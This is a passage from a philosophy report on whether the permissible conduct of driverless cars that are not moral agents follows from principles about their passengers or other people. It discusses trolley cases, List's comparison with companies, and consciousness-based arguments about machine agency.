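# Autonomous Machines That Are Not Moral Agents, and Whether Principles About Their Passengers Settle How They May Act

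## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. The passenger gives a destination and can then fall asleep while the car picks a route, brakes for a cyclist and swerves round a parked van. When an ordinary taxi swerves and hits somebody, the driver made it swerve, so we look first at the driver when we ask whether the swerve was permissible and who, if anyone, is to blame. When a robotaxi swerves, nobody in the car has done anything. The engineers who built its software decided months earlier how it would respond to situations of that general kind, and may never have thought of this one. The philosophical problem is whose conduct the swerve was, and by what standard to judge it.

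One answer is that the car itself swerved. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard calls the machine the "immediate agent" because it implements the decision to swerve or stay on course. But on what she calls the traditional view, a driverless car is not a moral agent, so nobody can sensibly blame it or hold it to a duty. This suggests that the car is a tool, and what a tool may do presumably depends on what the person using it, most obviously the passenger, may do.

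### Agents, patients and instruments

An autonomous machine selects and pursues goals within parameters set by people, without direct human control at the time. This is the engineering sense of "autonomous". A robotaxi chooses between two streets, for example, but people decided that it would carry passengers. It is not autonomous in Kant's sense, because it does not govern itself by moral law.

A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and so can have duties and deserve praise or blame. *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, builds on two philosophers' accounts of this. Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, though he admits that the capacity for free choice is poorly understood. Angela Smith holds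 that someone is morally responsible for a thing if others may in principle demand that she justify it, and may praise or blame her according to how well she does. Whether any machine could meet such conditions is disputed, especially when machines are compared with companies.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A being can be a patient without being an agent, as an infant is. A baby who screams through the night does nothing wrong, because she cannot see that her parents' need for sleep is a reason to stop. Yet anyone who hurts her wrongs her, even if her parents never find out. Most people think the same of a dog, at least to a degree. They think it has no duties, but that kicking it for fun wrongs the dog as well as its owner.

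An instrument is something through which a human being acts, so that what it does counts as that person's doing. A hammer is a simple example, and a car is another, though a driver can act through a car even by keeping still. Woollard imagines a driver who is distracted or too scared and fails to swerve as their car skids towards a pedestrian. She suggests that we would still treat the driver as doing harm, although the driver only refrained from acting, because we identify the driver so closely with the car that it works as an extension of the driver's body.

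Nobody stands in quite that relation to a robotaxi. The passenger clearly acts through the car in going to the airport. It is much less clear that he acts through it when it swerves, since he neither ordered nor foresaw the swerve. Calling the car an instrument therefore leaves open whose instrument it is, and the answer may differ from one piece of its behaviour to the next. Something that is not a moral agent may also be nobody's instrument. Nobody acts through lightning, for example, and Woollard points out that a person struck by it suffers a harm but no infringement of her rights. Woollard places the driverless car somewhere between a human agent and the weather, and much of the disagreement about the car is over where between them it belongs.

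### Two meanings of "moral status"

A machine's "moral status" can refer to how to judge its conduct or to what anyone owes it. Philosophers usually mean the latter. When St Amant and colleagues write that pedestrians and passengers both have moral status, they mean that the interests of both count, which is why a car that must choose between them presents a dilemma.

The two questions can have different answers. We owe the baby a great deal but do not judge her conduct. The reverse seems true of a robotaxi. People judge what it does, saying that it should have stopped, but hardly anyone thinks that scratching its door wrongs the car. On the traditional view, it is imprecise even to say that the car should have stopped. Woollard argues that unless driverless cars are moral agents, they are not strictly subject to moral demands, and that a statement about what morality requires of the car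 is really about what ethical guidelines or the law could reasonably require of its design.

She finds it plausible, as the philosopher Christian List holds, that an autonomous machine could have rights in the way a university does. Because the machine lacks conscious experience, it does not matter for its own sake. Its rights would therefore be derivative, meaning that which rights it has would depend on whether its having them served those who do matter for their own sake.

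### Three claims to keep apart

The passenger thesis is a precise version of the idea that a machine is its passenger's tool. It holds that everything that is morally true of an autonomous machine follows from principles about what its passengers may do, must do and are liable to suffer. A person is liable to a harm if they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to suffer it. They can be liable without deserving the harm or being to blame. On this view, if a passenger would have to brake for a child in the road, so must the car. If the passenger would be free not to attempt a rescue that endangered their life, the car need not attempt it either.

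The human thesis is wider. It holds that every moral principle about autonomous machines follows from principles about human beings in any role, including designers, owners, regulators and the people the machine might hurt. The opposing claim is that there is at least one machine-specific principle, meaning one about autonomous machines that cannot be derived from principles about human beings. All three labels are this report's own, because the literature has no settled names for these positions.

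Passengers are human beings, so anyone who accepts the passenger thesis must accept the human thesis, but someone could accept the human thesis and reject the passenger thesis. Suppose a company stops cleaning the sensors on its robotaxis, and one of them fails to detect a cyclist. That car should not have been on the road. The sleeping passenger had no duty to inspect the sensors and no means of doing it, so principles about passengers do not explain what went wrong, while the company's duty of care explains it completely. A defender of the passenger thesis could answer that this is a fact about the company, not the machine. The harder cases are those where that answer is not available. Even a case that refuted the passenger thesis might not refute the human thesis.

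Either the human thesis is true or there are machine-specific principles, but not both. Machines clearly need rules of their own, but this does not settle the matter, because a rule that applies only to machines may still rest on human duties. For example, Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that an automated vehicle should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He thinks this is right even if we start by assuming that a person at a railway switch should divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The rule for the car thus differs from the verdict on the person, but Lawlor bases it on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed among people.

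Timing is a simpler example. A driver who sees a child in the road has perhaps a second to react, and it would be unfair to hold her to what she would have decided after a week's thought. Because a robotaxi's designers do have a week to think, the standard for the robotaxi can be stricter, although both standards rest on the principle that nobody should demand of people what they cannot do.

In these examples, the rule for the machine is derived from human principles in the sense that it follows from moral principles about people together with ordinary facts about the machine, such as when its behaviour is settled and what it can detect. The human thesis needs this sense of derivation. It allows a rule that robotaxis should brake for dogs, since designers and owners have a duty to spare the dog. Conventions are harder to classify. Woollard suggests that a society might decide to treat driverless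 cars as if they were agents, so that moral prohibitions on harming people applied to the cars in their own right. If people adopted such a convention to protect people, a defender of the human thesis could count it as another product of human interests. An opponent could say that the convention, once in force, establishes a principle about what cars may do that does not judge any human's conduct.

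### Doing harm and allowing harm

Many of the cases that test these claims depend on whether someone does harm or merely allows it. Woollard introduces the difference with an example in which a poisonous snake has bitten a man called Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly.

In the case she calls Push, a boulder blocks Bob's road. He can clear the way only by pushing the boulder down a slope where another man, Victor, lies trapped. Freeing Victor or driving round would take too long. Bob pushes, and the boulder crushes Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would keep him from reaching the hospital in time. He drives on, and the boulder crushes Victor.

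Victor suffers the same death in both cases, and Bob would have to give up his own life to prevent it. Still, people commonly judge that Bob may drive on in Non-Interpose but may not push in Push. Some readers feel that a man may do anything to save his life. Woollard advises them to imagine less and less serious injuries to Bob until they reach a harm that he may avoid by letting Victor die but not by killing him.

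Philosophers describe the two judgements as a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow harm. The constraint forbids harming someone, and it can hold even when the harm would prevent more harm. The permission leaves a person free not to prevent a harm when preventing it would demand too much of them. Neither is absolute. Some philosophers, such as James Rachels and Michael Tooley, have denied that our judgements really follow the distinction between doing and allowing, and those who accept the distinction disagree about why it matters. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn argued that it matters because the victim's right against interference is stronger than any right to be helped. Samuel Scheffler based his explanation on the agent instead. Woollard's account draws on both, holding that a person's body and belongings are truly hers only if others may neither interfere with them nor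 commandeer them.

This disagreement matters more than usual when a robotaxi replaces Bob as the driver. Victor is still a human being with whatever claims he had before, so victim-centred reasons against harming him should still apply. Agent-centred reasons may not, because the robotaxi has no life of its own to lead. Woollard adds that we cannot assume that designing a machine to do harm matters morally in the same way as doing the harm oneself.

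### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known cases in this field involve a runaway trolley, or tram. In Foot's original 1967 version, the driver has lost his brakes and can either stay on a track where he will kill five workmen or steer onto another where he will kill one. Most people think he may steer. Foot contrasted him with a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth person for his organs, which most people think monstrous. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling 2019) reports her explanation that the driver has to choose between killing one and killing five, whereas the surgeon has to choose between killing one and letting five die.

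Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and the bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge in front of it. Most people think pulling the switch is permissible but pushing the man is wrong. Foot's explanation does not account for this difference, because in both cases the bystander kills one person by acting and lets five die by doing nothing.

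By "the trolley problem", most philosophers mean the problem of explaining this difference. Frances Kamm proposes that diverting the trolley is itself the event that saves the five, and the death on the side track follows from it, while on the bridge the man's being hit is only a means by which the five come to be saved. No proposal has won general agreement, and Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, suspects that none will. He cites the psychologist Joshua Greene's finding that a majority approve of dropping the large man onto the track through a trapdoor worked by a switch but disapprove of pushing him. It is hard to believe that a trapdoor makes the moral difference, and Königs concludes that judgements about particular crashes deserve less trust than general principles.

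In the driving version of the dilemma, a driverless car can stay on course and hit five pedestrians, or swerve and hit one. Critics reply that this will hardly ever happen. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face the dilemma, and that one moving fast enough to face it is unlikely to have the control needed to choose. Keeling grants the point for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. He notes that no real gas is ideal, since none consists of particles that take up no space and collide without losing energy, yet the ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. An imagined case can likewise hold everything fixed except one feature and show whether that feature makes a difference. Some engineers and psychologists have proposed that avoiding harm should be the main safety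 goal for any driver. If harm were all that mattered morally, the surgeon would be obliged to kill his patient, so that one imagined case is enough to show that something else matters too.

The largest omission in these cases is risk. The bystander knows that the one will die and the five will live, whereas a car has only probabilities. Goodall (2020), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, first published in 2016, warns that the trolley problem could keep the public from considering any other ethical question about these vehicles, and proposes risk management as an alternative. Also in 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.

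Keeling answers with the standard model of choice under uncertainty. The car assigns a credence cr(ωᵢ) to each way ωᵢ the world might be, and a value u(xᵢ) to the outcome xᵢ of its action in that world. It should choose the action with the greatest total Σ cr(ωᵢ)u(xᵢ). Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the car assigns a credence of 10% to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, a value of −1 to a hard stop, and a value of −10,000 to killing the pedestrian. Stopping scores −1 and carrying on scores −1,000, so the car should stop. Keeling says trolley cases help to settle the values in this sum, for instance whether a death the car causes should weigh more than a death it fails to prevent.

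That reply is partly fair, but it assumes that a constraint against killing can be written as a number. Many who believe in such constraints think that no quantity of small benefits could outweigh them. A case in which death is certain also doesn't show how small a risk of killing someone is acceptable, and every moving car poses some such risk.

The other omission is responsibility. Nyholm (2023) remarks in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that when a student asks whether the person on the footbridge would go to prison, the teacher usually tells her to set that aside. Nobody can set responsibility aside after a real crash. In 2016 an experimental Google car caused a collision with a bus, and Google admitted partial responsibility. Later that year a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished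 from the bright sky, and Tesla denied all responsibility. Trolley cases also treat everyone on the tracks as equally innocent, but on the road one person's recklessness may have created the danger. Kamm, a leading theorist of these cases, agrees with Antti Kauppinen that in real crashes some people may be more liable to harm than others.

Keeling responds that a feature does not stop mattering because other features matter too. He concedes more on the engineering. Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a trolley-like situation as input and return the permissible actions. He accepts that this cannot work, because cars do not have enough information about the people involved and because their behaviour comes largely from trained networks without explicit rules. Designers can still use the cases to learn which considerations count. Nyholm has doubts about the analogy but now thinks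 it should be one method among several, which seems right.

In both the switch and the footbridge trolley cases, a human being decides and acts on the spot. This feature is awkward for the passenger thesis, though neither side of this dispute dwells on it. Woollard points out that the driverless car removes that person, so even a perfect solution to every human trolley problem would not apply to the car unchanged.

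## A driverless car compared with a company: can a machine be a moral agent?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that operated it, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Some philosophers conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible for the deaths, along with its staff. If they are right, a moral agent need not be a human being. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a driverless car could, in principle, be a moral agent too.

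### Beliefs, goals and the power to act

List first has to show that a company is an agent, and that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is more than shorthand for what its managers want. He argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property, just as physicists have grounds for believing in gravity. Economists explain what a firm does by treating the firm itself as having goals and information, and theorists of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

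An intentional agent, on his definition, meets three conditions:

- Some of its internal states represent the world as being a certain way, and so work as beliefs.
- Other states set what it aims to bring about, and so work as desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings under the guidance of both, pursuing its goals in the light of its beliefs.

A robotaxi seems to meet all three conditions. It keeps a running estimate of where a cyclist is and how fast she is moving. It has a destination and outcomes it avoids. It brakes because of both the estimate and these goals, and would behave differently if either were different. List counts driverless cars among the artefacts that make their own decisions, but thinks some simpler machines may be only advanced tools.

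These conditions are about what a state does, and they are easy to confuse with a weaker test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the example of a chess computer, whose moves we predict best by supposing that it wants to win and thinks a certain move will help. On Dennett's view, nothing further has to be true inside the computer. List treats successful prediction as good evidence that the three conditions hold, but he thinks an entity could be predictable in this way without having the states. This disagreement matters for the question of consciousness, because List cannot dismiss questions about what is really going on inside the machine.

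A sceptic may grant all this and still say that the agency belongs to the people behind the company or the car. For companies, List answers with a result from the theory of voting. In an invented example, three directors of a robotaxi company agree to recall a car if and only if its brakes have a certain fault and the fault is dangerous. Ada thinks that the brakes have the fault and that it is dangerous. Ben thinks that they have it but that it is harmless. Cleo thinks that such a fault would be dangerous but that these brakes don't have it. Two of the three therefore believe that the brakes have the fault, and two believe that such a fault is dangerous. If the company adopts both majority views and reasons from them, it recalls the car, even though Ben and Cleo think it should not. The company's decision depends on what the directors think, but it can differ from what most of them think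 about the recall.

There is no such theorem for cars, and List says he does not need one. Directors' attitudes make up the company's attitudes, so somebody had to show that the company's attitudes do not reduce to the directors', whereas engineers' attitudes only cause the car to be as it is. Parents similarly help to shape their daughter's character, but the decisions she makes as an adult are not theirs. Misselhorn makes a similar point about game-playing programs, whose designers could not beat them and cannot foresee every move.

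The car's own agency does not free its makers from responsibility. List thinks that people are responsible for what a machine does to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and he denies that unpredictability alone excuses them. The car can also be both an agent and an instrument, just as an employee is plainly an agent even when her employer acts through her.

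### From goals to responsibility

Dogs also pursue goals, but we don't think they have duties. List therefore adds three conditions for being responsible. The entity must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements; it must have the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it; and it must control which option it takes. He assumes that these conditions, suitably refined, are both necessary and sufficient. He also warns that an entity doesn't become responsible just because it would be convenient to have someone to hold responsible, as it would be after a hurricane.

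A well-run company can meet the conditions for moral agency. Its compliance department or ethics committee may conclude that a practice is wrong, and the company may then stop it. Outsiders can also give the company reasons and demand reasons in return, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". A dog is not conversable, because we can train it or fence it in but cannot argue with it.

List imagines a driverless car that must either hit a child on the road or swerve, which would break the mirror of a parked vehicle or slightly injure the passengers. The car has the knowledge it needs only if its sensors have detected the child, and it has control only if its brakes and steering still work and there is time to use them. Ordinary engineering can supply both, at least sometimes. Moral judgement is much harder to supply, because nobody can write down the right response to every such situation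 in advance. List therefore concludes that the car must be able to assess situations for itself.

He describes two ways of building this in. Engineers can program moral constraints, which makes it easier to verify beforehand that the car will comply, but moral norms are extremely hard to state precisely enough. Or they can train the car on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the morally desirable response. This may come closer to human judgement, but it is harder to know beforehand how reliably the car will behave.

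Either method seems unlikely to produce a machine that meets List's own condition. A car that has learned from examples to brake for children may brake every time without having anything that amounts to a judgement that running over a child is wrong. It would behave well, but nobody could reason with it. List claims that electronic hardware is no barrier in principle to meeting the condition, not that any existing machine meets it.

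The comparison with companies supports even that claim less than it first seems to. When a company responds to reasons, some person in it has considered them, and a car has no staff to do this. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever means, and that a machine might do so through some other mechanism. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that only humans could be conversable. But the company is still an example of a responsible agent whose parts include conscious reasoners, and the dispute is over whether an agent without such parts can be responsible.

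List proposes that regulators license autonomous systems for high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take it on in full. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, objects that demanding "moral" machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a machine's quality. One could accept that objection and still agree with List about what a machine would need to be a moral agent.

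### The argument from consciousness

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2017) argue in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* that robots cannot be agents at all. They go on to draw a surprising conclusion about how machines ought to behave, but the argument about agency stands by itself:

1. An agent must be capable of intentional action.
2. Acting intentionally means acting for a reason.
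3. Acting for a reason requires a belief or a desire.
4. Only a conscious being has beliefs or desires.
5. Robots are not conscious, so they are not agents, and therefore not moral agents.

The steps from agency to belief and desire follow a standard theory that goes back to David Hume. Misselhorn illustrates it with a trip to the library. Her reason for going is her desire to read *Anna Karenina* together with her belief that the library has a copy. Without them, she has merely ended up there. List accepts this, since beliefs and desires are part of his definition of an agent. He also agrees that present machines are not conscious. Both sides mean phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature, for example when it feels pain. List thinks consciousness occurs only where information processing is as integrated as it is in a mammal's cortex,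 and he finds no such integration in companies or conventional computers.

List rejects the claim that only a conscious being has beliefs or desires. In his view, a state is a belief because it represents how things are and guides action accordingly, whether or not the agent feels anything. He treats consciousness as a condition for mattering in one's own right, and in a note he explicitly denies that responsibility requires it.

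List states this view more than he defends it. Semler (2025) defends it more fully in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She imagines a team of engineers and philosophers who can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and she argues that they could still build a moral agent. To show that beliefs need not be felt, she gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on this when she packs her passport for Zurich, though there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. Desires are less straightforward, because some theories tie them to pleasure. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she may not feel any wanting. An intention to raise one's arm may also be unfelt.

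Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so these examples show only that a conscious person can have a particular belief or desire without feeling it, not that a being with no feelings could have one. A defender of Talbot and his co-authors can say that Kaitlyn's unnoticed state counts as a belief only because she could bring it to mind. Semler's better argument is that the leading theories define belief by representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience. Anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary therefore needs a different theory of belief, and a reason for it besides wanting to exclude robots.

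The dispute becomes harder when it turns from belief in general to moral understanding. On an account Semler borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler sees nothing in these reasoning abilities that requires feeling. Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it has not felt every kind. Semler answers that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

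That answer seems too hasty. We can't imagine the octopus's pain, but we know what pain is, which is all Véliz asks for. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. But she can fairly ask why having felt some pain, perhaps only a stubbed toe, should turn a large body of knowledge about harm into real understanding.

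Both positions have consequences that many people will dislike. Anyone who sides with Talbot and his co-authors has to say that the ferry company, strictly speaking, did nothing, unless they can explain how its members' consciousness makes the company an agent too. They also have to say that a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly like a human but has no experience, does not act. This applies even to the zombie Semler describes, which injures somebody, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation.

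List and Semler have to accept that there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. Such a machine could be guilty of a serious wrong even though nothing anyone did in response would be good or bad for it. Robert Sparrow, who writes on military robots, has argued that a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished, which makes it hard to see what holding it responsible would involve. List's comparison with companies partly answers this. A company feels nothing when a court fines it or a regulator withdraws its licence, yet we still regard these as ways of holding it responsible. But a fine on a company also affects people who mind losing the money, whereas withdrawing a robotaxi's licence would presumably bother only its owners.

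### Judgement and the right reasons

Two years earlier, Purves and Jenkins had made a related case about autonomous weapons with Bradley Strawser (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015). According to a summary of their paper in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought existing objections to these weapons were too contingent. For example, an objection to poor aim no longer applies once the aim improves. They wanted objections that would hold however good the machines became.

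One objection is that moral judgement cannot be codified. No finite set of rules tells us what to do in every case, so a machine that runs on rules cannot do what a person of good judgement does. Semler replies that this objection is about how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. A machine need not follow a fixed set of moral rules, and List already concedes that no complete set of instructions for a car is possible. The objection is probably weaker now that engineers train much of a car's behaviour instead of writing it out. Its defenders could say that a trained network still runs a formal procedure, even though nobody wrote it. They would then have to show that no such procedure could match good judgement, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can write the rules down.

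The other objection is that even if a machine's decisions were as good as a human being's, it could not make them for the right reasons. On this view, the machine is like a soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred, or a sociopath whom moral reasons do not move. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if we were certain he would never hit a civilian.

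The racist acts for bad reasons, while Purves and his co-authors hold that the machine acts for no reasons, so the comparison with the sociopath is closer. Whether that comparison succeeds depends on the dispute about belief and desire. Semler describes a nonconscious agent that believes helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right. She says that if it helps the stranger because of this belief and desire, it has acted for a moral reason. Anyone who disagrees must deny that the agent had the belief or the desire, or show that moral reasons require something more. A later short paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also disputes the argument of Purves and his co-authors.

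### Moral agents in a thinner sense

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) avoid these difficulties by requiring less of a moral agent. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. A robotaxi that learns from its journeys plausibly qualifies, because it can kill people or avoid killing them.

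They also distinguish accountability from responsibility. Something is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of a good or evil action. Responsibility, with the praise and blame that go with it, requires intentions and other mental states that the machine may lack. A rescue dog that finds a child under the snow is accountable for a good action, but it doesn't deserve the moral credit that its handler might. Similarly, people can properly correct an accountable machine that does evil by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

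This way of speaking has some practical use. If investigators find that the car's own learned behaviour caused a crash, they know what to correct, even if they never find a person to blame. But Semler rightly calls such accounts highly revisionary, because most people who ask whether a car can be a moral agent want to know whether it can have duties. Floridi and Sanders answer a different question, since their moral agent can be the source of an evil without having broken any obligation.

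James Moor's classification, which Misselhorn sets out, adds further categories between a tool and a person. A watch that helps its owner get to an appointment on time has ethical effects. A cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is too close has its designers' concern for safety built in. An "explicit ethical agent" recognises morally relevant information and works out a decision from it, somewhat as a chess program works out a move. A "full ethical agent" also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor advises engineers to aim for the explicit kind. List would presumably say that a good enough explicit agent is already responsible, while Talbot and his co-authors would say that it is still only a sophisticated alarm. A present-day robotaxi may not even be an explicit agent, since it can slow down for a pedestrian without representing her safety as a moral consideration.

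### A character that somebody else installed

Suppose engineers built a robot with moral judgement, emotions, consciousness and the capacity to reflect on its own values. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that it might still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities. The roboticist's usual reply, a promise to add the missing capacity to the next model, therefore doesn't answer their objection.

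They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her priorities as fully when she reflects on them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in their histories.

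Beth's case is subtler than the one in Himma (2009), *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, where a man cannot help what he does because he has been injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. Beth is calm and reasonable, and does what she thinks best. According to Mele, her values undermine her autonomy because they are "compelled", meaning that she did not arrange to have them and her psychology prevents her from doing anything that would let her shed them. Mele extends this to a being that a devil creates with such values.

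Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in the same position. It may learn a great deal that nobody programmed, but it needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers supply a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the robot learns to behave in ways that score highly. The robot did not choose this function and apparently cannot get rid of it, so the actions that result from it are not fully the robot's own.

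Hakli and Mäkelä respond to the objection that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. They argue that the kind of influence matters, and that a normal upbringing leaves room for change. They imagine a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and after a long crisis becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

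Their answer faces a problem because human beings don't choose their first motives either. The mercenary could reject his father's values because he already cared about something else, presumably other people's suffering, and he did not choose to care about that. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compelled values need not come from an agent, so a robot that evolved in a simulation would be no more autonomous than a programmed one. But then it is hard to see why evolving on a savannah should make human beings any more autonomous. If having one motive that an agent neither chose nor can give up is enough to rule out autonomy, few people are autonomous. If it isn't, the robot's reward function need not prevent it from being autonomous, provided the robot could revise enough of what it built on that function.

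Their argument also leaves out obligation, which bears directly on what a car may do. Suppose Beth, hurrying to her office under the influence of her new values, sees a pedestrian in the road. We might blame her less for driving on than we would blame Ann. But she can see that the pedestrian's life is a reason to brake, and she surely has a duty to do so. A manufactured history may therefore make a machine less blameworthy without releasing it from obligation.

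### Present systems, and what is ours to decide

Semler's view allows that machines could be moral agents in principle, but very few things qualify now. She says that young children, animals, cash machines and simple chatbots do not, and that we are a long way from building a genuine artificial moral agent. She grants that some existing systems can apply concepts accurately, including moral ones, but applying a concept accurately may not amount to having it. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A system that can produce only the familiar combinations has probably learned phrases rather than concepts.

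Systems based on language models are hard to classify under this test. Such a system can explain why running a red light is wrong, respond to an objection and extend the point to an unfamiliar example, and these abilities look very like the ones on Hills's list. A network that turns camera images into steering commands can do none of this. Suppose a company puts a language model in its robotaxi, and after the car swerves and crashes, the model produces a thoughtful explanation and an apology. If a separate network did the steering, the explanation may have no more to do with the swerve than a press officer's statement has to do with a decision she was not told about. List's conditions require the moral judgement to guide the conduct, so talking fluently about morality is not enough to meet them.

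One way to look for that connection is to see whether criticism changes what the machine does next. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes the name "machine guilt" for an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after an error. A robotaxi with such a state would at least respond to a complaint, but people could still dispute whether it had revised its moral views or only its estimate of braking distances.

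The comparison with companies has also become less clear-cut, because a company may now include machines that contribute to its decisions. The programme for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy. If a robotaxi operator is such a group, the car might be part of a responsible agent without being a responsible agent itself.

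Perhaps no discovery will settle these disputes. Nyholm has suggested that whether an automated system counts as an agent may be partly for us to decide. People developed the idea of an agent for human beings and animals, and their past use of it may not determine whether it applies to a car that has goals but no feelings. Adopting the convention Woollard envisages, of treating driverless cars as if they were agents, would be one such decision.

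A parliament can make a car a legal person, as it has done with companies, and require insurers to pay for the car's mistakes. But it cannot pass a law that makes the car able to recognise a child's life as a reason to stop. If the car lacks that capacity, treating it as an agent is a policy that must be justified in terms of the people it serves.

If a car were a moral agent, the passenger thesis would be false. The car would have its own duty not to run over the child, just as a human chauffeur does. That duty would hold whether the passenger was awake, asleep or a baby in a car seat, so it could not come from a principle about what the passenger may do. The passenger thesis is therefore worth testing only on autonomous machines that are not moral agents. Nearly everyone in this dispute, including List, thinks today's driverless cars are such machines.

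## A machine built to kill and a robot on a footbridge: may a non-agent do what people may not?

A programmer designs and deploys a machine that will kill a woman named Agatha. If the machine is not a moral agent, it does no wrong in killing her, any more than a falling tree would, but the programmer has obviously done something terrible. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves hold that robots are not moral agents because they are not conscious. They think the best machine would override people's rights whenever that led to a better outcome, but they use Agatha's case to argue that it doesn't follow that anyone may build one.

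### Why the best machine would maximise

As Woollard reports, they picture a "continuum of agency" with the intentional acts of human beings at one end and earthquakes at the other, and they place autonomous machines nearer to the earthquakes. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Something that is not an agent has no duties, and nobody can properly praise or blame it.
2. What it causes can still be good or bad.
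3. So the only moral claims that apply to its behaviour are claims about how good or bad the results are.
4. So it would be best if these machines behaved as a maximising consequentialist would, always doing whatever has the best results.

If lightning is going to strike either one hiker or five, it is better that it strikes the one, and it would be silly to object that the one has a right against the lightning. Unlike lightning, however, a robot behaves as somebody has decided it will, and that person has duties. *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, summarises the conclusion that the ethics of robots ought to be consequentialist, but that this does not make it permissible for human beings, who are moral agents, to create such robots.

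The word "should" in the title of Talbot and his co-authors' chapter, *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, therefore presumably means only that it would be better if machines behaved in a certain way, as it would be better if the lightning struck one hiker. But Woollard notes that they also describe a consequentialist robot as "violating duties", which something without duties cannot do. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, deny that today's machines have moral obligations, so what a machine "ought" to do must mean something other than a moral obligation. Thomson claimed that a toaster ought to toast bread, since a toaster that doesn't is defective. In that sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier properly orders it to, even at an innocent civilian.

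The last step of the argument also needs more support than it gets. Francis and Karhu imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, killing the hostages along with the kidnappers. Because everybody knows this, probably nobody takes hostages. They use the example to argue that we may program a machine to do what a person in its place ought not to do. The example also counts against the claim that the best machines are maximisers. A maximising robot would presumably negotiate in an actual kidnapping, but a city that used such robots would have more kidnappings. The world with the best results may therefore contain machines that would not choose the best result in every situation.

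### When a designer may build it anyway

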